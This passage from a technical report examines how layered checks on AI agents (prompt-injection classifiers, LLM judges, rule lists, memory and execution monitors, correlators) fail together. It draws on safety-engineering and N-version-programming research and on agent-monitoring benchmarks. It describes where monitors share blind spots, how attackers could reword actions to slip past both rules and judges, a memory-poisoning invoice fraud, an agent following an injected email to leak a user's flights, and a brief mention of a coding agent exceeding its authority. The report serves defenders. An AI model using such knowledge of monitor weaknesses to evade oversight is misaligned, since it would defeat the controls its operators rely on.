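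Three yes-or-no verdicts allow 256 different rules. Pfister and colleagues searched all of them for the one with the highest value of

$$V = (1-\lambda) \times (\text{share of attacks stopped}) + \lambda \times (\text{share of legitimate use let through}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on legitimate use.

| Weight λ | "Or" | "And" | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
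| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

At a weight of 0.75, having no defence at all would score 0.75, so "or" was worse than nothing by this measure.

A short calculation can replace the search. Blocking a pattern of verdicts adds $(1-\lambda)$ times its share of attacks to $V$ and subtracts $\lambda$ times its share of legitimate prompts. Blocking therefore increases $V$ if the pattern's likelihood ratio is above $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. This is Neyman and Pearson's rule again, and it already allows for dependence between checks because it uses measured frequencies of whole patterns. The weights in the table correspond to thresholds of a third, one and three. In the three-check example, even an operator who considered a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm would need a threshold of about 10, or a weight of 0.91.

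The best rule's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team seems to have chosen and scored the rules on the same prompts. At most 60 of those prompts were harmless, so a single harmless prompt changes the result by nearly two percentage points. The harmless prompts were also deliberately difficult. On ordinary ones, the full set of defences wrongly refused about 2% with GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, but 11% with the older GPT-3.5. Guarding a chatbot's password is also a much narrower task than monitoring an agent's plans, memory and tools.

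*LlamaFirewall* (2025) tested a combination closer to that job. This open-source system from Meta has an early filter, PromptGuard 2, which is a small classifier that uses little compute. A second check, AlignmentCheck, uses a large language model to look for subtler signs that someone has hijacked the agent's goal. On AgentDojo, the two checks together gave better protection than either alone. Compared with using neither check, the combination cut the attack success rate by about 90%, from 17.6% to 1.75%, but also cut the task completion rate by about 10%, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

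Later work on AgentDojo tested other guards, and some interfered with ordinary work much more than this pair did. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 of 32 to 13. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. A fixed text filter stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar drop on a revised AgentDojo, where an undefended agent completed 82% of tasks without any attack and an agent with an injection detector completed 41%.

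If any single check can block the agent, the strictest one limits which tasks the agent can finish. Adding a better check to the first guard in *CT0* could stop more attacks but probably wouldn't recover the ten lost tasks.

### Adding up evidence over time

So far, each check has given one verdict per session, but in practice a check may run at every action, and small error rates add up. The classifier in Claude Code wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one action in about 18% of harmless sessions with 50 actions. False alarms probably cluster in unusual sessions, which would make the true figure lower, but an operator still can't treat a rate per action as a rate per session.

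A correlator can instead keep a running sum of evidence. At each step $t$, it adds the logarithm of the new likelihood ratio, which is positive for suspicious signals and negative for reassuring ones:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log \Lambda_t\right).$$

The CUSUM test raises an alarm when its running sum $S_t$ passes a threshold. Abraham Wald developed tests based on such sums in the 1940s, and in 1954 E. S. Page added a rule that resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. Without the reset, months of harmless work by an agent would build up a large negative sum, and an attacker could do a great deal before the total became positive.

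The correlator also has to assign each sum to something, such as the whole agent or a single memory entry. Suppose, unlike in the original story, the memory check had fired on Monday when the agent saved M7, the entry with the false account. With the other checks silent, this adds log 4.1, or about 1.4. Each session in which no check fires subtracts about 1.1. If the correlator keeps one sum for the whole agent, two quiet sessions cancel Monday's evidence, and the sum is back at zero when an execution alert fires on Friday. If it keeps a sum for M7 and counts only the sessions that use that entry, Monday's evidence remains, and the combined ratio on Friday is about 19, compared with 4.5 for Friday's alert alone. This requires a log of which sessions used the entry.

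Repeated alerts are easy to overcount. If the wording of a legitimate entry triggers the memory check, the check may flag that entry every time the agent retrieves it. Treating ten such alerts as independent would give a combined ratio of about a billion, but they are one piece of evidence, so the correlator should count them once.

A cruder method is to count alerts and end the session after a set number. Pfister and colleagues tried this on game sessions in which the winning prompt got past all three defences. Players usually needed several attempts, and some earlier attempts set off an alert. Ending the session at the third alert would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

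The harm from false alarms depends on who the legitimate users are. With GPT-4o mini, the combined defences wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary prompts and 32% of awkward ones. Under the formula the team used, ending sessions at the third alert would cut off about 0.1% of ten-prompt sessions made up of ordinary prompts and two-thirds of those made up of awkward ones. The formula assumes that false alarms within a session are independent, but a user who spends an afternoon asking about ciphers will probably set off one after another. A few users would therefore be cut off repeatedly, even if most users are ordinary.

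### Predicting an unsafe state

A running sum measures how suspicious the past looks. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to collect a parcel are each safe on their own, but the danger grows while the robot is away.

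ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times. The stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the probability of the stove being turned on is about 17%. ProbGuard can also add one to the count of every physically possible move, so that a move absent from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.

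These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chance $r(s)$ of staying safe from state $s$ onwards follows from

$$r(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, r(s'),$$

with $r = 0$ in unsafe states and $r = 1$ in states from which no unsafe state is reachable. ProbGuard intervenes when $r(s)$ falls below a threshold. In one illustration, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, its chance of staying safe is 0.86, and the threshold is 0.9. ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's prompt so that the model can revise its plan.

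The team tested the method on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented most harm because it kept the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent gave a much better tradeoff between safety and completed work, at least when the agent was careless rather than under attack. A planted instruction might also include a command to ignore such warnings.

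ProbGuard was tested on a driving simulator whose driving software wasn't a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned of a violation 15.8 seconds ahead in the best of seven scenarios, but less than a second ahead in three others. It raised no false alarms on safe drives at that threshold. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.7 seconds' warning, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The safe drives came from only six scenarios, so these rates are rough.

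Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built each model from 30 recorded runs. For the household tasks, they calculate that a formal guarantee of accuracy to within 10 percentage points would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. If the state leaves out a fact that the future depends on, the estimates will be wrong however many runs the team records, and the guarantee wouldn't cover that error.

The result in the invoice case would also depend on which facts the state includes. An operator could define the unsafe state as a payment to an account that nobody has confirmed, and include in the state whether memory contains an account number from the open web. The chance of staying safe would then drop on Monday, days before anyone asked for a payment. Without that fact, Monday's state would be the same as after any other memory write. The state could also include the verdicts of the separate checks,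 though Wang, Poskitt and colleagues didn't test this.

### Models that read the whole record

All these methods depend on a person to choose the signals or the facts. The alternative is to train a model on labelled records of everything the agent did. *TRACE* presents a detector of this kind, also called TRACE. Its Compressor, a language model, condenses the record into 16 vectors (lists of numbers). Its Reader then takes the record and the vectors, and outputs a probability that the record as a whole is unsafe. The team trained the two parts together using only a safe or unsafe label for each record, so no one had to mark which steps were dangerous.

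TRACE, using Qwen3-8B, classified 91.6% of cases correctly on ASSEBench, a benchmark of agent records. MAGE, a monitor that updates a written memory as the agent works, got 83.1%, and Qwen3-8B with ordinary fine-tuning got 80.2%. All three scored between 92% and 94% on R-Judge, which has shorter records, so TRACE seems to help mainly when the evidence is spread out.

A smaller test addressed this directly. The team took cases from LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts, and sorted them by how the evidence was distributed. These are the hit rates:

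| Evidence of harm | TRACE | MAGE | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few clear signs in a long harmless text | 61% | 50% | 45% |
| An early cue that matters only much later | 63% | 36% | 39% |
| Parts that are harmless separately | 61% | 33% | 35% |

The last row comes closest to the task a correlator is designed for. TRACE did nearly twice as well as the others on it, but still missed about four in ten cases.

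Harmful cases are far more common in benchmarks than in real use, so benchmark accuracy can make a detector look better than it would be in practice. For Qwen2.5-7B on ASSEBench, the published figures imply that TRACE flagged 123 of 150 unsafe cases and 9 of 209 safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 19. This is not much better than the plan check in the example. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, about 2% of TRACE's alarms would be correct. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but TRACE would then miss more harmful sessions.

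Compressing a long record into sixteen vectors can preserve its gist, but probably not every recipient and account number, so the Reader also gets the original. Removing the vectors reduced accuracy on R-Judge from 93% to 48%. This drop is weaker evidence for the value of compression than it may seem, because almost nothing in the Reader was trained except its final layer. An ordinary fine-tuned model reached 92% on the same benchmark without any vectors.

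The Reader can misuse the text even when it has all of it. In one of TRACE's published failures, a user asked an agent to read an email, and the agent followed an instruction in it to look up the user's future flights and send them to another address. TRACE classified the record as safe because, according to the team's analysis, it treated the instruction as a legitimate part of the task. A rule about where private data may go would have caught this. TRACE also flagged a harmless case in which a user asked for an automation to disarm their home alarm when they arrived. In either case, an operator would have trouble finding out why TRACE made the mistake, because people can't read the vectors.

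TRACE needs the complete record before it gives a verdict, so it is better suited to reviewing actions afterward than to blocking them. It also reads at most 32,000 tokens (word pieces), which is too few to cover a busy agent's week. For TRACE to detect the invoice theft, another component would first have to select Monday's and Friday's tasks and combine them. Summarizing each day's work separately would save space, but Monday's summary would be written before the account number mattered and would probably leave it out.

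## Why layered defences fail together: lessons from software and safety engineering

Safety engineers have learned over decades that multiplying the miss rates of layered checks usually underestimates the share of harmful cases that get past all of them. For three checks that each miss 10% of harmful cases, this calculation gives 0.1%.

*Defence in depth*, a military term that nuclear engineers adopted for reactors, means using several barriers. US fire rules for nuclear plants, for example, require operators to prevent fires, to detect and put out any that start, and to make sure the reactor can still shut down safely if one keeps burning. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea, so a company may run one antivirus product on its firewall and another on its workstations.

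The fire rules followed a 1975 accident at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker testing for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled several emergency cooling systems at once, because cables for separate systems ran close together.

The psychologist James Reason published the best-known picture of layered defences in 1990. It shows each barrier as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Some holes come from a mistake on the day, others from a design fault that nobody has noticed for years. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. The picture helps explain why several imperfect barriers can be better than one good one, but it doesn't show how often the holes line up. This would be rare if they moved at random, but a single event can breach several barriers at once, as the fire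 at Browns Ferry did.

For two checks, A and B, the exact rule is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}).$$

If checks A and B each miss 10% of harmful cases, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. That is correct only if the cases that get past A are no harder for B than other harmful cases. If B misses half of the cases that get past A, the joint miss rate is 5%.

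### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Computer scientists relied on the same assumption in the 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming. Several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

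The programmers were 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all had the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

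Six of the program versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If version $i$ fails at rate $p_i$ and the versions are independent, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j).$$

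With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson measured the gap between the observed number $K$ and the prediction in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}} = 100.51,$$

where $n$ is the number of tests. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

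About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain the overlap.

### The dispute and two repeats

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process and inadequate tests, and that experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had given different results. In one of these experiments, a team removed 82 faults from six versions before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical.

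In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that a test of independence must check whether versions fail on the same input, not count identical faults. The UCLA papers didn't report whether theirs did. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Two checks on an agent could likewise have different weaknesses and still miss the same attack.

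The critics may have been right that a stricter process would prevent some shared mistakes, but they had no measurements of joint failures to support this. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did measure joint failures, using twenty programs it collected from four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that experiment also ruled out independent failures.

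Voting can still be useful despite both results. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. Based on the published failure counts, the vote would have failed on about one per million if the versions had failed independently. Voting therefore removed most failures, but the remaining failure rate was roughly 40 times what an engineer who assumed independence would have expected.

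In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They used different combinations of agents, models and programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

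That improvement came largely from outvoting unusual mistakes. One very poor program caused more than half of all single-version failures, and a majority vote usually removes its errors. Voting did little about the common mistake, which was to use the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. About a third of the groups of three still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each, more than the average for single programs.

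### Why hard cases get past several checks

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let the difficulty $\theta(x)$ of an input $x$ be the share of all the versions programmers might write that fail on it. If someone picks two versions at random, both fail on this input with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because the two picks are independent. The joint failure rate is the average of this over all inputs, which by the definition of variance is

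$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the joint failure rate obtained by multiplying the two versions' failure rates. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So in this model, two versions from the same population fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

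The same reasoning applies to checks and harmful cases. Suppose a typical check misses 1% of an easy half of the cases and 19% of a hard half. Its overall miss rate is 10%, so multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 for two checks. The variance of the miss rate across cases adds $0.09^2 = 0.0081$, which makes the true joint miss rate 0.0181. A case that gets past one check is 19 times as likely to come from the hard half as from the easy half, so the second check misses about 18% of these cases instead of 10%.

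The error grows with each added check:

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.34% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.012% | 12 |

Attackers make this worse if they learn which half of the cases is hard and use only that half, because two checks then miss 3.6% of the attacks. Some cases may also be impossible for any check of a given type to catch. If these make up 1% of all harmful cases, the joint miss rate stays above 1% however many such checks the operator adds. The invoice theft is probably such a case for checks that read only their own layer.

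Adding versions can also make majority voting less reliable. If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on that input. Eckhardt and Lee give examples in which reliability improves up to a certain number of versions and then declines. In one, seven versions are more reliable than any larger number.

Their model describes an average over all the versions that programmers might write, so two particular versions may do better and could even fail on entirely different inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual, because engineers can rarely estimate how much difficulty varies in a real system. An operator can use the model to see that multiplying failure probabilities is unsafe, but not to calculate a correct figure.

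### Checks that find different cases hard

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They allow two versions to come from different development methods, A and B, so that the same input can have a different difficulty for each. The joint failure rate is then

$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

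The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the methods tend to struggle with the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose method A misses 1% of one half of the cases and 19% of the other, and method B has the opposite pattern. Each still misses 10% overall, but in both halves the joint miss rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.19 = 0.0019.$$

This is about a fifth of the independent figure and about a tenth of what two checks of the same type achieve.

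Real checks won't be exact opposites, but some pairs come closer than others. Paraphrasing a planted instruction makes it harder to catch with a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, but has little effect on a check of where the text came from. If the program failed to record the text's source, the origin check will probably fail, but the filter can still examine the wording.

Buying checks from different vendors may not stop them from failing together. Ron and colleagues examined pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once. Of 146 such pairs, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language did not correct a misunderstanding of geometry. Similarly, classifiers from different vendors may have learned from similar examples of attacks.

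*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a stronger approach called functional diversity. For example, an aircraft may have several instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical principles, so they differ in their inputs as well as their design. Checks on planning, memory and execution are closer to this than to N-version programming because each reads different data. They lose part of that advantage if one language model makes all three judgements.

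Even small differences in input can help. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The systems survived 82% of the failures caused by software, because many faults appear only in particular states and the two machines were rarely in the same state. An operator could try something similar by giving a check the same text in two different arrangements. However, the Tandem faults were accidental, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past the check in both arrangements.

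### Common causes and the beta factor

Checks can also fail together because something they share breaks, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system meant to survive the loss of any one.

Karl Fleming, a nuclear engineer, proposed a simple way to estimate such failures in the 1970s. His *beta factor*, $\beta$, is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting every similar component at once. If each of two components fails with probability $p$, both fail with probability of about

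$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With a failure rate of 0.01 and a beta of 0.1, this is

$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108,$$

or about eleven times the 0.0001 that independence would give. The common causes account for over 90% of it. A third component would reduce the total only to about 0.001, so it would be better to spend the money on removing a common cause.

Engineers often choose beta using a checklist that covers, for instance, whether the components have separate cables, power supplies and maintenance teams. The result is a rough judgement, and nobody has the decades of failure records for agents' checks needed for a good estimate. The formula also assumes that a common cause disables every check, whereas some causes may affect only two out of three.

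### The correlator's own common causes

The records that let a correlator join signals are another source of common-cause failure. If the memory check, the execution check and the correlator all read from one log service, an outage in that service can disable all three.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases, independently, as long as the log works. The log is unavailable 1% of the time, and both checks then miss everything. Their joint miss rate is

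$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0199,$$

about double what it would be with a perfect log. If the operator improves both checks until each misses only 1%, the joint rate falls to 0.0101, nearly all of it from the outages. An attacker who can overload the log, perhaps by making the agent produce thousands of harmless events, doesn't have to wait for an outage.

A shared clock usually fails less visibly. If it jumps by an hour, a correlator that joins events within a time window may fail to link a memory retrieval to the payment that follows. Every check still works and every record arrives, so nothing looks broken. Mistakes in shared identifiers have the same effect, since a faulty update that gives two tasks the same identifier also gives the wrong history to every rule that relies on joined records.

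A shared language model could be worse, because both accidents and attacks can affect it. If the three checks and the correlator all use the same model, a planted text that gets past one may well get past the others. A vendor's update could also change all their judgements at once. Researchers have begun to measure how strongly the errors of different models overlap.

Some of these links are easy to remove. The program that runs the tools can pass each call directly to the execution check, which then works even if the log is down. The correlator can raise an alarm if a small test record, due every minute, does not arrive. It is also safer if the correlator can add alarms but not cancel those from single checks, since one bad join could otherwise cancel several correct warnings. The drawback is that staff must still deal with every check's false alarms.

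Operators also have to decide what the agent does when a check doesn't respond. Copilot Studio, for example, lets the action through. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that handled disagreement between programs differently. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between the two programs that controlled the wing flaps disconnected the system, because the crew had backup procedures for landing. An agent can usually hold a payment for an hour, so refusing payments when a check doesn't respond is a sensible default, although a failed log then stops all payments at once.

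### Evidence from antivirus products

Antivirus software is a closer comparison than missile programs, because its makers face opponents who try to avoid detection. Peter Bishop, Ilir Gashi and colleagues used VirusTotal, a public service, to run 1,599 malware samples through 32 antivirus products. Decoy machines on the internet had collected the samples over 178 days.

Pairs of products that flagged a file if either one did were significantly better at detection than single products, and larger groups did better still. The team also found that using products from different vendors could shorten the time a machine is at risk from a new sample, because one vendor may add a description of it before another does.

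This is good evidence that commercial products can differ enough to be worth combining, even though the vendors all work on the same problem. The study covered only the part of each product that recognises known malicious files, and it measured detection but not false alarms, which increase when any one product can raise an alarm. The samples were self-spreading programs. The gains might be smaller against an attacker who writes one file for one company, because the attacker can test it against many products first.

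Such direct measurement requires no assumptions about dependence, but it needs a lot of data. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 46,000 for once in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, even a pair of products that caught all 1,599 samples could have a true joint miss rate of nearly 0.3%. Anthropic's 52 real cases of its coding agent exceeding its authority would be far too few to confirm a very low joint miss rate for a stack of checks.

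Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent. An operator who claims that a stack of defences misses one attack in a million has therefore almost certainly multiplied the layers' individual miss rates, which assumes independence.

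### Can another barrier make a system less safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can cause accidents because they make a system more complex. He and Scott Sagan, a political scientist who developed the argument, add that staff may be less careful if they believe someone else will catch a mistake, and that managers may use the extra margin of safety to run the system faster.

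Leveson also argues in her later work that many accidents happen when every component works as designed but the components interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Adding a barrier adds interactions. Suppose a memory check wrongly removes an honest supplier's account number. The agent still has to pay the invoice, so it searches the web for the number, finds a page that an attacker has tampered with, and pays the false account. The check raised an ordinary false alarm and the agent tried to finish its task, but without the check the agent would have paid the supplier.

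N-version programming has another drawback that matters for joined monitoring. To compare versions while they ran, the UCLA team specified intermediate results that every version had to produce in a fixed order. The team could then repair a faulty version by giving it values from the others. Knight and Leveson object that this forced the programs to resemble one another, which reduced the diversity that was supposed to make them reliable. Some programmers also added internal variables that the specification didn't mention. The repair didn't reset these variables, which led to a disagreement between versions. A correlator similarly needs common formats and identifiers. The safest arrangement is probably to standardise the records of what happened and let each check interpret them differently.

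Defenders of redundancy point to operating experience. Todd La Porte and other researchers studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found that organisations with good training and overlapping responsibilities can run complex systems for years with few serious accidents. Littlewood and colleagues reported in 2001 that several safety-critical systems, including Airbus aircraft, used diverse software, with no reported catastrophe caused by a design fault in that software. They considered this only weak evidence of success, because the single versions may have been reliable enough anyway. They expected diversity to improve even very reliable systems, as long as the added complexity didn't cancel the gain.

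Boeing weighed the same considerations and decided against diverse software for its 777. Keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to find mistakes in the requirements. It did use different types of processor, because faults in processor design are common. Similarly, an agent's operator might do more good by spending the money for a fourth check on accurate source records, which would improve the existing checks.

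The complexity objection is strongest against barriers that change what the agent does next, as the memory check did when it removed the account number. A check that can only pause a payment and ask a person adds fewer interactions, though it takes that person's time and attention. Operators can test for harmful interactions by running the full set of checks on ordinary tasks, then switching off one part at a time, including the log, to see which other parts stop working.

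## How far checks on AI agents fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agents' tool calls miss the same harmful actions. The test set contains 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands and pieces of code, each labeled allow, warn or block. Yang counted misses on the 560 actions that a check should block. One of the five checks is a list of 174 text patterns from a monitoring system that Yang developed. The other four are *judges*, language models that read the proposed action and return a verdict: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

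| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |

Opus missed 59 of the 560 actions. Haiku missed 29 of those 59, or 49%, compared with 10.5% of all the actions. The rules missed 7 of the 59, or 12%, slightly below their overall miss rate. The actions Opus missed were therefore much harder than average for Haiku, but not for the rules.

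### How many independent checks a pair is worth

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent checks would produce the same joint miss rate. If $n$ independent checks each miss a share $g$ of harmful cases, they all miss a share $g^n$. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product). Yang calls $n$ the number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", with "layer" meaning a check and not a part of the agent.

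For Haiku and Opus, $g$ is 0.105, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.105} \approx 1.3.$$

For the rules and Opus, $g$ is $\sqrt{0.134 \times 0.105} \approx 0.119$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} \approx 2.1.$$

The second judge adds about a third of an independent check, and the rules add a whole one. A result above 2 means the two checks had slightly fewer misses in common than chance predicts, in this example 7 instead of about 8.

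The other pairs follow the same pattern. The six pairs of judges ranged from 1.2 to 1.6, and the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge ranged from 1.8 to 2.1. The three Claude models together came to only about 1.5.

The scale doesn't start at 1 unless the checks have equal miss rates. Suppose one check misses 50% of harmful cases, another misses 2%, and the first misses everything that the second misses. The first check then adds nothing, and the joint miss rate is 2%. But $g$ is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.02} = 0.1$, so

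$$n = \frac{\ln 0.02}{\ln 0.1} \approx 1.7.$$

Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value, or floor, next to each result, calculated by replacing $P_{\text{joint}}$ in the same formula with the smallest miss rate in the stack. For the rules and Opus the floor is 1.06, so their 2.1 reflects separate failures rather than a difference in accuracy.

### Why independence remains unproven

Seven joint misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval is 1.7 to 2.5 equivalent checks for the rules and Opus, and 1.2 to 1.5 for Haiku and Opus. The difference between the two pairs is therefore fairly certain, but it doesn't show that the rules and Opus are independent.

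Yang also tested for independence directly. The criterion, fixed before collecting the final Claude verdicts, was that the odds of the rules missing a case should change by no more than a factor of two, in either direction, when a judge misses it. None of the four pairs passed. Three had intervals too wide to pass even if the odds hadn't changed at all. The fourth, the rules with Sonnet, had enough data, but its interval ran from 0.36 to 1.35, which extends below the lower limit of 0.5.

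All four pairs passed a looser test requiring a correlation below 0.30. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed as a pair, although the odds of one missing were 8.5 times as high when the other missed. Yang therefore discarded the looser test and concluded only that the study detected no dependence between the rules and the judges.

The test set also favours the rules. Yang had tuned them on 300 of the actions. When an action in another group of 630 exposed a missing rule, the project team added the rule and kept the action in the test set. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of these groups. In the remaining group, which covers cloud services and other areas that the rules weren't written for, they missed 52.9%. With that miss rate, the rules would let through about half of the harmful actions that a second check misses, even if the two checks fail independently.

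On RedCode-Exec, a set of risky shell commands from another team, every check missed more than half of the cases. Pairs that combined the rules with a judge were a little under halfway from complete overlap to independence, while pairs of judges were only 11% to 19% of the way. Mixing rules with judges therefore still reduced overlap more than pairing two judges, but its advantage was much smaller than before.

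No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a harmful action that matches none of them, then look for wording that also gets past the judge. The study also has only one author, who developed the rules and took the test sets from the same project. But Yang does report seven conclusions that later analysis overturned, including a claim that the rules and judges are independent.

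The study's most important limit for monitoring across layers is that all five checks read only the text of a single proposed action. None reads a plan or a memory entry, so the study can't show how often a planning check and a memory check fail together. Its harmful actions are also mostly commands that a reader could recognise as dangerous from the text. The transfer in the invoice example looks ordinary by itself, so it would probably get past the rules and all four judges. On a test set full of such cases, the five checks could miss almost exactly the same actions.

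### When a request for human review counts as a catch

The checks in Yang's study can also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the rules for 3 and the Claude models for between 2 and 17. Apart from those for RedCode-Exec, the figures above count "review" as a catch. Yang repeated the analysis with "review" as a miss, on the grounds that nobody had actually stopped the action, and lists five conclusions that changed:

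| Result | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and those of other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Extra cases it catches when added to the Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent checks in a pair that includes it | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

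Under the first scoring, GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge, and its errors seem to overlap unusually little with those of the other judges. Under the second, both its accuracy and its overlap are ordinary. Yang calls all five changes reversals, though the last two change the strength of a result but not its direction. In each case, counting "review" as a catch favours the judge that uses it most.

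The right scoring depends on what the reviewer does, and Yang had no data on reviewers. In Anthropic's test, people asked to approve an agent's commands rejected only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous ones. At that rate, reviewers would stop about 6 of GPT-5.5's 47 cases, and its miss rate would be nearly 9%. Reviewers who know that a judge has flagged the action might do better. Until an operator has measured how well its reviewers do, reporting both figures is safest.

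### What a check adds to the ones already there

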